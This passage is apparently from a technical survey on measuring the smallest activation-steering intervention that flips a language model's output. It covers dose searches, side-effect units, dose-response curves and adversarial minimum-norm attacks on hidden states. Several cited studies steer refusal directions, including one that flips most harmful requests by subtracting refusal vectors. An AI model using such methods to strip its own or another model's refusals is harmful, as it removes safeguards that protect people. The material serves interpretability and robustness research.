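Adding a vector of length 5 at all 100 tokens of a prompt is a different intervention from adding it only at the last token, even though the length at each steered position is the same. Attention computes a key and a value from each earlier state. The key determines how much weight that token gets, and the value carries its content. Adding the vector at every position changes all the keys and values that the final token uses. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) proves that, in a fixed context, steering existing tokens can change these keys and values so as to reproduce the effect of adding tokens to the prompt. It also finds that steering more positions does not necessarily make the match hold better when the input changes.

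*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports that the choice of token positions to steer changes both the effective strength and the point at which the text breaks down. For a Llama model, the paper's maximum multiplier was 80 at the last prompt token, 5 at all prompt tokens, and 3 at all prompt and generated tokens. For a Gemma model, the maximums were 50, 5, and 3.

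Moving an intervention by one token can change whether it works. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) used a steering vector to try to move the correct option from A to B in multiple-choice questions that Llama-3.2-3B was writing. Steering often worked at the second-to-last token but had little effect at the last token, at any layer. The gap was smaller with vectors derived from a classifier. Steering at more positions doesn't guarantee better control either. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), steering at more points in arithmetic solutions changed more outcomes but mainly increased the number that got worse.

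A report of a causal margin should therefore name the steered positions and give the length at each. If the experimenter needs one number for a joint change, the natural choice is

$$\|\Delta\| = \sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|^2},$$

which gives 50 for a push of 5 at each of 100 positions. This total does not make the joint change equivalent to a push of 50 at one token. During generation it also grows with every steered token, so the length per token and the number of tokens are more informative. *Genesis Steering* steers the last prompt token and every generated token, and its doses are lengths per token. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) separates the two quantities explicitly, by steering each position with probability $p$ and leaving the vector's length unchanged.

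### Units based on side effects

The KL divergence between the output before and after an intervention measures disturbance directly, but as a measure of a flip it partly repeats the logit gap. If the preferred token has probability $p_a$ and its rival $p_b$, making them equal requires a divergence of at least

$$p_a \ln\frac{2p_a}{p_a+p_b} + p_b \ln\frac{2p_b}{p_a+p_b}.$$

For "is" and "are" in Schiffman's sentence, which have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.06, the minimum divergence is 0.20, whichever layer or direction the experimenter uses. Off-target divergence avoids this minimum by leaving out the tokens that the intervention is meant to change. The experimenter rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, both before and after the intervention, and compares the two distributions.

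Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive the step that changes a concept with the least disturbance. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the final state with respect to $h$. Let $H$ be the Fisher information of the softmax, which here is the covariance of the unembedding rows under the model's current probabilities. For small steps,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^\top H J.$$

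The matrix $G$ is the Fisher information pulled back to the hidden state. It gives a large size to steps in directions that change the predictions a lot and a small size to steps in directions that hardly change them.

Now let $q$ be the gradient of the concept's score with respect to $h$, and require a change of $\rho$ in that score, so that $q^\top\delta = \rho$. The step that meets this condition at the lowest cost is

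$$\delta^* = \frac{\rho}{q^\top G^{\dagger} q}\,G^{\dagger} q,$$

where $G^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. The cost of this step is $\rho^2 / (2\,q^\top G^{\dagger} q)$. If $G$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the shortest step, $\rho q/\|q\|^2$, as for a linear probe. The result minimises the total disturbance. Wang and colleagues prove that it also minimises the off-target part if all the word pairs that define the concept, such as "run" and "runs", have the same log-odds.

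The shortest step and the least disruptive step can differ, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose $q = (1, 1)$ and the score must rise by 2. Let $G$ be diagonal with entries 0.09 and 0.01, so the output is much more sensitive to the first coordinate.

| Step | Change | Length | Approximate KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0.050 |
| Least disruptive | (0.2, 1.8) | 1.81 | 0.018 |

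Both steps raise the score by 2. The least disruptive step is 28 per cent longer than the other but disturbs the output about a third as much, because it moves mainly along the coordinate that has little effect on the output. The choice of unit therefore affects both the direction and the size of the smallest flip.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on verb forms in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They pushed each state until the target forms had a set share of the probability, and recomputed the direction along the way because the approximation holds only for small steps. The same procedure with $G$ replaced by the identity caused more off-target divergence, by median factors of 1.30, 1.79 and 2.45 in the three models. For the two larger models, these figures cover early and middle layers, and the advantage of using $G$ was no longer significant at about three quarters of the depth.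 The comparisons exclude cases in which either method missed the target.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, propose a similar criterion that needs no derivatives. Their method, COAST, rescales the state to length 1 and looks for a new state $x$ of the same length with a chosen cosine to the target direction. Among the states that qualify, it looks for the one with the lowest collateral damage,

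$$(x-h)^\top \Sigma\,(x-h),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the average of $hh^\top$ over ordinary text. Directions in which activations are typically large are therefore costly. If all directions are equally costly, the solution is a plain rotation towards the target.

FishBack's matrix depends on the prompt and on how the later layers respond, whereas COAST uses one matrix of activation statistics for all prompts. The two matrices can lead to different steps. In the example above, suppose activations vary mostly along the second coordinate, so that $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 9. The example omits COAST's constraint on length, because in two dimensions it would leave at most two candidate steps. Minimising COAST's objective then gives the step (1.8, 0.2), whose approximate KL divergence is 0.146, eight times that of FishBack's step.

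On Qwen2.5-14B, Nguyen and colleagues found that accuracy on six benchmarks fell as collateral damage rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. But they got these results by varying the steering strength, which would also increase plain distance. A comparison with plain rotation isolates the effect of the weighting better, and in that comparison the average accuracies differed by at most about 0.3 percentage points in four models.

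An experimenter can also set a limit on side effects and test whether a flip occurs within it. Raj allowed a dose only if the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy stayed within a set limit on each of three benchmarks. When the limit was 1 percentage point, 37.5 per cent of the settings chosen this way stayed within it on new data and still changed the behaviour, compared with 72.7 per cent when the limit was 3 points. Some of the chosen settings also damaged abilities that the three benchmarks do not cover.

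Matching control vectors by their side effects also tests the effect of direction more fairly than matching them by length. A random vector of equal length may fail to flip an answer only because it hardly disturbs the output. Raj therefore also compared the steering vectors with control directions that caused the same off-target divergence, and the steering vectors still changed the target behaviour substantially more.

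## Finding the smallest step along a chosen direction

Once an experimenter has fixed a direction, finding the causal margin becomes a search over a single number. Let $v$ be a steering vector and $u = v/\|v\|$ the same vector scaled to length 1, so that adding $\alpha u$ moves the state by exactly $|\alpha|$. The margin along $u$ is

$$m_u(h) = \min |\alpha| \quad \text{such that} \quad F(h + \alpha u) \neq F(h).$$

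### One prompt

The search starts with a coarse grid of doses in both signs. The experimenter finds the smallest dose on the grid that flips the answer, then narrows the gap between it and the next dose down by bisection. Suppose that a model prefers "is" to "are" by 3 logits, that the state norm is 50, and that $u$ points from singular to plural. The (invented) logit gaps between "is" and "are" are:

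| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards plural | 3.00 | 2.95 | 2.85 | 2.30 | −1.60 | −4.00 | garbled text |
| Towards singular | 3.00 | 3.05 | 3.10 | 3.30 | 3.60 | 3.70 | garbled text |

The flip lies between 4 and 8. A run at 6 gives "is", 7 gives "are", 6.5 gives "are" and 6.25 gives "is". Each run halves the interval, so these four runs narrow it from 4 to 0.25. The experimenter reports the upper end, 6.5, which is 13 per cent of the state norm. In the singular direction, the answer did not flip before the text broke down, so the entry for that direction is "more than 16".

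Testing both signs of a steering vector guards against it having the opposite of its intended effect. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which steers models to be more or less sycophantic, used four strengths in each sign, from 50 to 500 for a Qwen model and from 500 to 5,000 for a Gemma model with larger activations. It needed one strength for all questions, so it chose the strength using half of them and tested mostly on the rest. One sign is enough when the target answer determines which to use. For example, *Genesis Steering* subtracts its refusal vectors on harmful requests and adds them on harmless ones.

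### Prompts that never flip

Suppose the experimenter repeats the search on nine prompts with a maximum dose of 20. Six flip, at 3, 4, 5, 6.5, 8 and 11, and the other three don't flip by 20. Statisticians call those three values censored, because the experimenter knows that each margin exceeds 20 but not by how much. The median of all nine is the fifth smallest, 8, and a third of the prompts never flipped. Dropping those three as missing would give a median of 5.75, which makes the direction look more effective than it is. If more than half the prompts never flip, the experimenter can report the median only as "more than 20".

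The mean smallest step is too low if it leaves out directions that never reached the threshold in the range tested. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) took sparse autoencoder features linked to refusal and searched a grid from 0.25 to 20 for the smallest coefficient that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points over 100 prompts. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 23 features reached the threshold at a coefficient of 2, 39 at 3, 25 at 5 and one at 10, while 12 never reached it. The reported mean of 3.39 covers only the 88 that did. Counting the other 12 at 20, their lowest possible value, raises the mean to 5.4. The median is 3 either way. At layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, however, 46 of 100 features never reached the threshold, and the reported median of 5 covers only the other 54. The median of all 100 would be among the largest few of those 54 values.

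The grid also limits precision, since a threshold recorded as 3 could be anywhere above 2 and up to 3. The keyword search used to count refusals caught only 57.5 per cent of them, so Khan and colleagues think their thresholds are probably too high.

*Genesis Steering* reports a more extreme case. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it compared a vector built from a whole pool of safety data with one built from 256 examples that a statistical score had picked as likely training data. The whole-pool vector flipped 92.0 per cent of the harmful requests, and 3.2 per cent of prompts were lost to degenerate text. The vector from the selected examples flipped only 29.2 per cent, and 40.9 per cent of prompts were lost. Yet the median doses at the first flip were similar on the two sets of harmful requests, at 5 and 6.5 for the whole pool and 6 and 6 for the selected examples. It is therefore worth recording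 why each search stopped, to distinguish a prompt on which the text broke down at a dose of 12 from one on which the model still answered fluently, and unchanged, at 20.

### The shape of the response

The plural row of the invented table shows the usual pattern. The gap hardly changes at doses up to 2 and drops steeply between 4 and 8. At higher doses, the effect levels off or the text breaks down.

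The flat stretch is the activation plateau. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, measured it by rotating states instead of lengthening them. From a state $h$ and a perpendicular unit direction $u$ they form the circle

$$\gamma(\theta) = \|h\|\left(\hat h\cos\theta + u\sin\theta\right), \qquad \hat h = h/\|h\|,$$

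pass every point on it through a block of layers, and compute how fast the output moves as $\theta$ grows. Around states from ordinary text the speed is low, so the layers squeeze nearby states together and a small push mostly disappears. In random directions the speed peaks about 90 degrees away, though how soon the plateau ends depends on the direction.

The effect levels off at high doses because layer normalisation discards the length of the state. Once the added vector $\alpha u$ is much longer than the state $h$, almost nothing of the original prompt remains at that position. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the limit that the next-token probabilities approach as $\alpha$ grows.

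Between these extremes, the probability of a single word often rises and then falls. To see why, suppose the steering happens at the very end of the network, where the logit of token $k$ is $z_k + \alpha b_k$. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_k = b_k - \sum_j p_j b_j.$$

A token gains probability while its slope $b_k$ exceeds the current average slope. The average keeps rising because steering shifts probability towards tokens with large slopes. Each token therefore peaks when the average reaches its $b_k$ and then declines, except that tokens with the largest slope always gain and those with the smallest always lose.

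Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved this pattern for a simplified model in which each concept is a separate set of words, and observed it in eleven real language models. In the simplified model, the probabilities of words outside the target concept peak at lower doses than those of words inside it. The total probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve and does not fall later. An outcome such as "any plural verb" is therefore a better choice than one such as "are", at least until the text breaks down.

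### When bisection goes wrong

Bisection assumes that every dose above the margin also flips the answer. This assumption can fail even in the simple model when the answer must flip to a particular word. Suppose that at dose $\alpha$ the logits are 4 for "is", $1 + \alpha$ for "are" and $-8 + 2\alpha$ for "both". Then "are" leads only for doses between 3 and 9. An experimenter who tries only doses 2 and 10 will record no flip to "are".

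When an earlier layer is steered, the layers above it can produce several separate windows of step size in which the answer flips. Suppose the answer flips between 3 and 5, reverts, and flips again above 11. Bisection between 0 and 16 tests 8 (no flip), 12 (flip) and 10 (no flip), and converges on 11, more than three times the true margin. The remedy is to scan upwards from zero in small steps and bisect only within the first interval that ends in a flip. *Genesis Steering* tests every whole-number dose for a similar reason, and counts a prompt as flipped if any tested dose produces a coherent answer of the target type. A scan can still miss a window narrower than the spacing between tested values, so the result remains an upper bound.

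When answers are sampled, the same step size may flip the answer on one run and not on the next. After a single misleading run, ordinary bisection permanently discards the half of the range that contains the threshold. Probabilistic bisection keeps a probability distribution over the threshold's location. It tests the median, then shifts probability toward the side the result favours without ruling out the other.

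Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 16, and each test indicates the correct side 80 per cent of the time. The first test, at 8, gives a flip. The probability that the threshold lies below 8 rises to 0.8, and the new median is 5. A test at 5 gives no flip, which moves the median to about 6.9. The probability that the threshold lies above 8 is still 0.32, so later tests can correct the first result if it was wrong.

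McKenzie and colleagues used probabilistic bisection to calibrate their steering strengths. Each answer tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed, so a single score was weak evidence of whether the average was above or below the target. Close to the threshold, a run gives the correct direction only about half the time, and the assumption of 80 per cent reliability fails. Repeating each dose and taking the majority result helps with this. It doesn't help when the response rises and then falls as the dose increases, because the method also assumes that the response crosses the threshold only once.

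### Potency and efficacy

With many prompts, an experimenter can fit a curve to the average response at each dose. A common choice has four parameters:

$$r(\alpha) = r_0 + \frac{r_\infty - r_0}{1 + e^{-k(\alpha - m)}}.$$

Here $r_0$ is the floor, $r_\infty$ the ceiling, $k$ the steepness and $m$ the dose that gives half the effect. Pharmacologists call a drug potent if $m$ is low and efficacious if the ceiling is high, and a drug can be one without the other.

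If each prompt flips at its own margin and stays flipped at higher doses, the fitted curve approximates the share of prompts whose margin is at most $\alpha$. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, the half-effect dose $m$ is the median margin. If the ceiling is instead 0.4, $m$ is the dose at which 20 per cent of prompts have flipped, and the median margin is infinite because most prompts never flip. A direction can therefore have a low half-effect dose and still fail on most prompts.

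Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, fitted such curves to the same steering vectors in two settings. One was ordinary chat. The other was an agent scaffold, in which the model worked over several turns with tools that returned fixed dummy results. The vectors either induced refusals or suppressed them. In six cases that passed Pinto's validity check, the half-effect doses were:

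| Model and purpose of the vector | Chat | Agent | Agent divided by chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2-7B, suppress | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B, induce | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, suppress | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |

The ceilings in the two settings agreed to within about 0.013, so mainly the dose changed. (Pinto doesn't infer equal efficacy from this, because a vector that suppresses refusals reaches its limit at zero refusals, regardless of how many there were at the start. Pinto also uses the term "coherent efficacy" for a separate measurement of whether the text is still coherent at a given dose.) The shift for Qwen2.5-3B is indistinguishable from zero. The one clear increase, for Llama, is no longer significant if the fit excludes doses above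 the validity limit.

Earlier work had compared steering in chat and in agents by the ratio of the effects at one dose, but Pinto shows that this ratio can mislead because it depends on the dose. For the refusal-inducing vector on Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio was 10.05 at one dose and 0.835 at another. At a dose near 20, the effect is halfway up its curve in the agent but still near its minimum in chat, so steering looks far stronger in the agent. At high doses, both effects are near their maximum and the difference vanishes. Differences in state norm don't explain the shifts in half-effect dose, because the agent's states were 9 to 14 per cent shorter in all five cases Pinto checked, which would move every half-effect dose in the same direction.

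In a seventh case, the fit was wrong because it included incoherent text. The refusal-inducing vector on OLMo-2-7B produced a response of 0.995 in the agent at dose 30 and −0.005 at dose 43, but only 23 per cent of the outputs were coherent at the first dose and 1 per cent at the second. The fitted curve was upside down, with a midpoint of 37.1. According to the fit, the agent needed 20.4 units more than chat. Judged by the dose at which the observed response first passed one half, it needed 3.6 units less than chat. Pinto excluded the case. Plotting the raw responses beside the fit would make such an error obvious.

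### How far a push stays linear

The slope of the logit gap at dose zero is a poor guide to where the flip occurs when the gap starts on a plateau. A gradient gives this slope, and dividing the gap by it predicts the flip without a sweep. In the invented table, the gap falls by 0.05 over the first unit, so a straight line predicts a flip at 60, but the actual flip came below 6.5.

*A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, computes how far the straight line can be trusted. It expands the model's loss along the direction:

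$$L(\alpha) \approx L(0) + g\alpha + \tfrac12 c\,\alpha^2 + \tfrac16 t\,\alpha^3,$$

where $g$, $c$ and $t$ are the first three directional derivatives, each of which costs about one pass of automatic differentiation. The radius is the dose at which the sizes of the quadratic and cubic terms add up to a fraction $\tau$ of the linear term. Solving for it gives

$$\alpha_{\text{lin}} = \frac{3}{2|t|}\left(\sqrt{c^2 + \tfrac83\,\tau\,|g|\,|t|} - |c|\right).$$

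With $g = 1$, $c = 2$, $t = 3$ and the post's default tolerance of 0.5, the radius is 0.41. The formula gives a smaller radius than the tolerance requires when the quadratic and cubic terms have opposite signs and partly cancel, but it does not bound terms beyond the cubic.

The post tested the formula on eight models of 130 million to 3 billion parameters, using 120 inputs for each, seven ways of finding directions and a random baseline. It compared the predicted radius with the measured radius, which is the largest push at which the response still passed a test of linearity. Within each model, the correlation between the two was 0.49 to 0.80, counting only inputs where the test could resolve a radius. The post also tested the conventional full-strength push, which adds the direction with a multiplier of 1. Across 43 combinations of model, layer and method, this push failed the linearity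 test on 52 to 100 per cent of inputs, with a median of 92 per cent. A broader summary over all eight models has a median failure rate of 89.2 per cent and a minimum of 38.8 per cent.

The same problem affects attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the old and new activations. In the post's tests on three model families, the estimate captured between 23 and 47 per cent of the real patch's effect. These figures cover only combinations of model and layer with a clear enough signal, and they do not hold in general. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces the error to the omitted quadratic term, and so predicts large errors for Pythia-410M and small ones for GPT-2 on the same task. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error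 in GPT-2, so running real patches on a handful of components can correct much of it.

A push can still work outside the linear range. The post tested its radius as a steering strength on a benchmark in which a model must forget dangerous knowledge while keeping its other abilities. The standard fixed strength succeeded, although it was 3.1 times the radius at the loosest tolerance and 53.7 times at the tightest. At every tolerance, the radius-based strength removed less of the dangerous knowledge and still damaged the other abilities too much. When the task was to steer a chat model's personality, radius-based strengths beat the largest fixed multiplier on both effect and coherence for 37 of 45 prompts according to one judge model, but for only 21 according to another.

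Better approximations have similar limits. Wang and colleagues estimate the KL divergence with a quadratic term and derive a radius within which the cubic remainder stays below a chosen fraction of that term. *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling models and agents, proves a similar bound for smooth readouts of the state and concludes that experimenters still need to test a range of doses. They can use a gradient to choose where to start testing, but they can confirm a flip only by running the model at the final dose.

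### Steering as movement between basins

Finlayson and colleagues propose that states from ordinary text sit in basins, regions that the later layers contract, and that steering works by moving a state across the barrier into a neighbouring basin. On this account, the curve is flat while the state remains in its original basin and steep where it crosses the barrier.

To test for barriers, they drew circles through pairs of states and measured how fast the output changed along the arc between them. Pairs from real text had a barrier between them, a stretch where the output changed quickly. Pairs of synthetic states, built to match the statistics of real ones, usually lay in the same basin. Barrier height separated real pairs from synthetic pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996 across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real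 pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen synthetic pair, so 0.5 is chance.

They found a similar structure along steering directions. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, states from refusals and from compliant answers fell into different basins along the refusal direction. The researchers asked the model why the sky is blue and moved only the state at the first token of the reply to the low point of the refusal basin. The model refused, and the states at the following tokens lay in the refusal basin without further steering. This is only one example, but it shows how flipping the state at one token can determine a whole answer.

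The stronger evidence comes from switching Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese. When the researchers varied the angle along the English–Chinese direction, the top token changed from English to Chinese as the state passed from one basin to the other. They then set the strength separately for each input so that the state landed at the lowest-speed point of the next basin. A fixed strength may fall short on one input and overshoot on another. The strength they chose is larger than the causal margin, which ends where the answer changes, so it leaves some room for error.

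The researchers compared this rule with the raw vector, with the best fixed strength from a tuning set, and with an oracle that chose the best strength for each input after seeing the results. The figures are shares of top tokens on 10,000 positions in each kind of English text:

| Strength | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, other web text | Chinese, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw vector | 17.2% | 18.7% | 58.6% |
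| Tuned fixed strength | 11.2% | 8.2% | 74.8% |
| Set per input | 10.6% | 6.6% | 77.9% |
| Oracle | 4.4% | 3.9% | 82.4% |

The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to neither language. The headline gains of 19 per cent fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4 per cent more Chinese ones are relative to the tuned strength on the other web text, and amount to 1.6 and 3.1 percentage points. On Wikipedia, the source of the tuning set, the per-input rule closed only about a tenth of the gap to the oracle in non-Chinese tokens, compared with more than a third on the other text. The rule therefore helps mainly on text for which nobody has tuned the strength. Even the oracle left some tokens unflipped, mainly because states in the middle of an English word often kept producing English at every strength.

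## Finding the smallest step in any direction

A sweep along one steering vector misses any shorter step in another direction that would cause a flip. An experimenter who allows every direction has to find the direction and the length together. A formula gives both exactly at the last layer, but no such formula exists for earlier layers, so the experimenter has to use search methods from research on image classifiers.

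### An exact answer at the last layer

Let $z$ be the vector that the unembedding matrix multiplies, $w_k$ the matrix's row for token $k$, and $a$ the token with the highest logit. The gap between $a$ and a rival $k$ is $g_k = (w_a - w_k)^\top z$. By the result of Khorasani and colleagues given earlier, the shortest step that closes it has length $g_k/\|w_a - w_k\|$. If any new top token counts as a flip, the margin is the smallest of these lengths over all rivals, as *DeepFool* shows for linear classifiers in general:

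$$m(z) = \min_{k \neq a} \frac{g_k}{\|w_a - w_k\|}.$$

Suppose that two rivals have the following (invented) values:

| Rival | Logit gap | $\lVert w_a - w_k\rVert$ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| B | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

B is the runner-up because its gap is smaller, but A takes a shorter step to reach. A step of length 1 can close A's gap by 1.5 and B's by only 0.8. An experimenter who checked only the top two tokens would report a margin of 3.0 instead of 2.0. Checking the whole vocabulary takes one matrix calculation and no further model runs.

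A step of 2.0 towards A ties A with the old top token, and no other token can be ahead of them, since all the others are at least 2.0 away. A step of 3.0 towards B ties B with the old top token, but A may be ahead of both. This happens if the directions towards A and B are less than about 48 degrees apart. The distance of 3.0 is therefore only a lower bound on the step needed to make B the answer. The exact figure is the distance to the nearest point where B's logit is at least as high as every other token's, which a standard quadratic programming solver can find.

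Pushing along the target token's row works less well than pushing along the difference between the target's row and the current token's row. Khorasani and colleagues show that it multiplies the gain by $\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between these two directions. It can even increase the current token's lead over the target. If the current token's row is twice the target's, its logit rises twice as fast. They tested both objectives on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using Wikipedia sentences in which the verb must agree with the subject. The score for changing the property was 0.94 with the difference and 0.74 with the target alone, while unrelated properties survived equally well. A separate probe produced these scores from the altered states, so they don't measure how many verbs changed.

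The HDMI method takes 30 gradient steps of a fixed size and uses the final state, even if an earlier step had already flipped the verb, so it does not search for the minimum either. When several words would be acceptable, it adds up their logits and subtracts those of the others. The result can be positive even when one of the others has the highest logit. For example, if the target is a plural verb and the logits are 5 for "is", −2 for "was", 4 for "are" and 1 for "were", the result is 2, although "is" still has the highest logit.

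### Before the final normalisation

The vector $z$ is not quite the residual stream, because the model rescales the state just before the unembedding. Llama and Qwen models use RMS normalisation, which divides the state $h$ by the root mean square of its $D$ entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. With $\gamma$ for the vector of gains and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry,

$$z = \sqrt{D}\;\frac{\gamma \odot h}{\|h\|}, \qquad g_k = \frac{\sqrt{D}}{\|h\|}\; n_k^\top h, \qquad n_k = \gamma \odot (w_a - w_k).$$

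The factor in front of $n_k^\top h$ is always positive, so the gap is zero exactly where $n_k^\top h = 0$. Despite the normalisation, the boundary is still a flat hyperplane, and it passes through the origin. The distance from $h$ to it is $n_k^\top h/\|n_k\|$. Dividing this by the state norm gives the sine of the angle between the state and the hyperplane:

$$\frac{m_k(h)}{\|h\|} = \frac{n_k^\top h}{\|n_k\|\,\|h\|} = \sin\varphi_k.$$

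If $D$ is 4,096 and every gain is 1, the normalised state has length 64. The distance to rival A, 2.0, is 3.1 per cent of that length, which corresponds to an angle of 1.8 degrees. If the state has length 300 before normalisation, the shortest step to rival A at that point is 9.4. In real models the gains differ from entry to entry, so the calculation has to use $n_k$, and the nearest rival before normalisation may not be the nearest after it.

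GPT-2 also subtracts the mean of the entries and adds a learned bias after rescaling. The bias adds a constant to each gap, which turns the boundary from a hyperplane into a cone, the set of states at one fixed angle to an axis. The distance to the cone still has a closed form, the length of the mean-subtracted state times the sine of the angle between that state and the cone, if that angle is below 90 degrees.

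### Searching at earlier layers

Below the last layer, each gap is a curved function of the state. DeepFool handles this by repeatedly treating the gaps as straight. Applied to a hidden state, it works as follows:

1. Run the later layers from the current state, and compute the gap $g_k$ and its gradient $\nabla g_k$ for each rival, always measured against the original top token.
2. Pick the rival with the smallest $g_k/\|\nabla g_k\|$, which would be the nearest if the gaps were linear.
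3. Move the state by $-g_k \nabla g_k/\|\nabla g_k\|^2$, the shortest step that would close that gap.
4. Repeat until the top token changes.
5. Multiply the total step by 1.02, to make sure that it ends beyond the boundary.

Each rival token needs its own gradient, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the experimenter has to limit the search to a few leading candidates. Bisection between the original and final states then removes any overshoot along that line.

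The 2015 paper's perturbations were about a fifth as long as those of the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, and about a tenth as long on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. According to the paper, the procedure is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation.

A two-dimensional example shows how far DeepFool can be from the shortest step. Suppose a step $(x, y)$ leaves a gap of $4 - x - y^2$, and the flip happens when the gap reaches zero. Small moves along $y$ barely change the gap, but larger ones shrink it quickly, as on an activation plateau. At the starting point the gradient has no $y$ component, so DeepFool moves straight along $x$ and reaches the boundary at $(4, 0)$, a step of length 4. The shortest step that causes a flip is $(0.5, 1.87)$, which has length 1.94. Bisecting along DeepFool's line can't shorten its step, because $(4, 0)$ is already the nearest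 flip on that line.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, turns the search into a single minimisation. With the squared length as the measure of size, the quantity to minimise is

$$\|\delta\|^2 + c \cdot \max\left(g(h+\delta),\, 0\right),$$

where $g$ is the largest other logit minus the target's logit. The constant $c$ sets how much length the search will accept in exchange for closing the gap. In the two-dimensional example, the minimum for any $c$ below 1 leaves the answer unchanged, and for any $c$ above 1 it is exactly the shortest flip. The search must start slightly off the line $y = 0$, since otherwise the gradient never points along $y$.

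Against a real network that classifies images of handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. With $c$ above 1 it always succeeded but found longer perturbations. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to find the smallest $c$ that works. The result was within 5 per cent of the best result over all values of $c$ in 70 per cent of cases, and within 30 per cent in 98 per cent of cases. Even that best result may be larger than the true minimum.

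Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, replaced the constant with a limit on the step's length that changes during the search. Until the method finds a flip, it sets the limit to the step's current length plus the gap divided by the gradient's norm, the same linear estimate that DeepFool uses. After that, it shrinks the limit by a small percentage whenever the current state gives the new answer, and expands it whenever the state gives the old answer again. Between these adjustments, it moves the state down the gradient and pulls it back inside the limit. The adjustments get smaller over time, and the method keeps the shortest flip it has found. In the example above, a search started slightly off the line $y = 0$ would slide along the boundary from near $(4, 0)$ towards $(0.5, 1.87)$.

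The method can also start from a point that already has the other label, first moved closer to the original by a ten-step binary search. In a language model, that point could be the internal state from a prompt with a different answer, if inserting that state flips the answer.

Hidden states are simpler to search than images in one respect, because their entries have no fixed limits. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and Carlini and Wagner tried three ways of enforcing this. But without limits, the search can move far from the states that the model would produce on its own.

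### How close the searches come

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of such attacks on image classifiers, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The true minimum is unknown, so they used the shortest perturbation that any of the attacks had found for each image. For each attack, they plotted the share of images still classified correctly against the length of the perturbation and compared the area under this curve with that of the best-of-all curve. A score of 100 per cent means that the attack matched the best result on every image. The scores below are for Euclidean length on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs:

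| Search | Score |
|---|---|
| DDN, a close relative of the fast minimum-norm attack | 92.9% |
| Fast minimum-norm attack | 90.8% |
| DeepFool, Foolbox library | 40.6% |
| DeepFool, ART library | 32.3% |

The Foolbox version of DeepFool used only about a quarter of its allowed passes, and allowing more would not have helped, because it stops at its first flip. None of the attacks ranked first uses a fixed step size, and nearly all of the top attacks normalise or project the gradient, which separates step size from gradient size. HDMI does neither, which is another reason not to treat its final distance as a margin.

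An attack's score also depends on how it is coded. The attack APGD scored 95.9 per cent on ImageNet in one library and 36.2 per cent in its original version. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original used cross-entropy as its loss, while the library used a ratio of logit differences.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combined several searches and kept the shortest flip for each image. They added random restarts and runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes, though any wrong class counted as a success. With 12,000 passes per image, the combination scored between 98.4 and 99.95 per cent for Euclidean length on 13 classifiers that they had not used to design it. But the score was again measured against the best result from their own pool of attacks, so a shorter flip that every attack in the pool missed would not lower it.

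Any flip that a search finds proves that the margin is no longer than that step, but a failed search doesn't rule out a flip that it missed. Searches can therefore overestimate the margin, which affects comparisons as well as absolute numbers. Mickisch and colleagues measured distances with DeepFool and found that misclassified images were closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. Their comparison holds if DeepFool overestimates by a similar factor for both groups, but if it overestimates more for correctly classified images, the measured difference is too large.

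Both benchmarks cover only image classifiers, and their search budgets would require a lot of compute on language models. At 12,000 passes per search, measuring 1,000 prompts at each of 32 layers would take 384 million passes. It would take less compute to run one or two good searches throughout and apply the full combination only to a small sample, to estimate how much the one or two searches overestimate the smallest step.

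### Lower bounds

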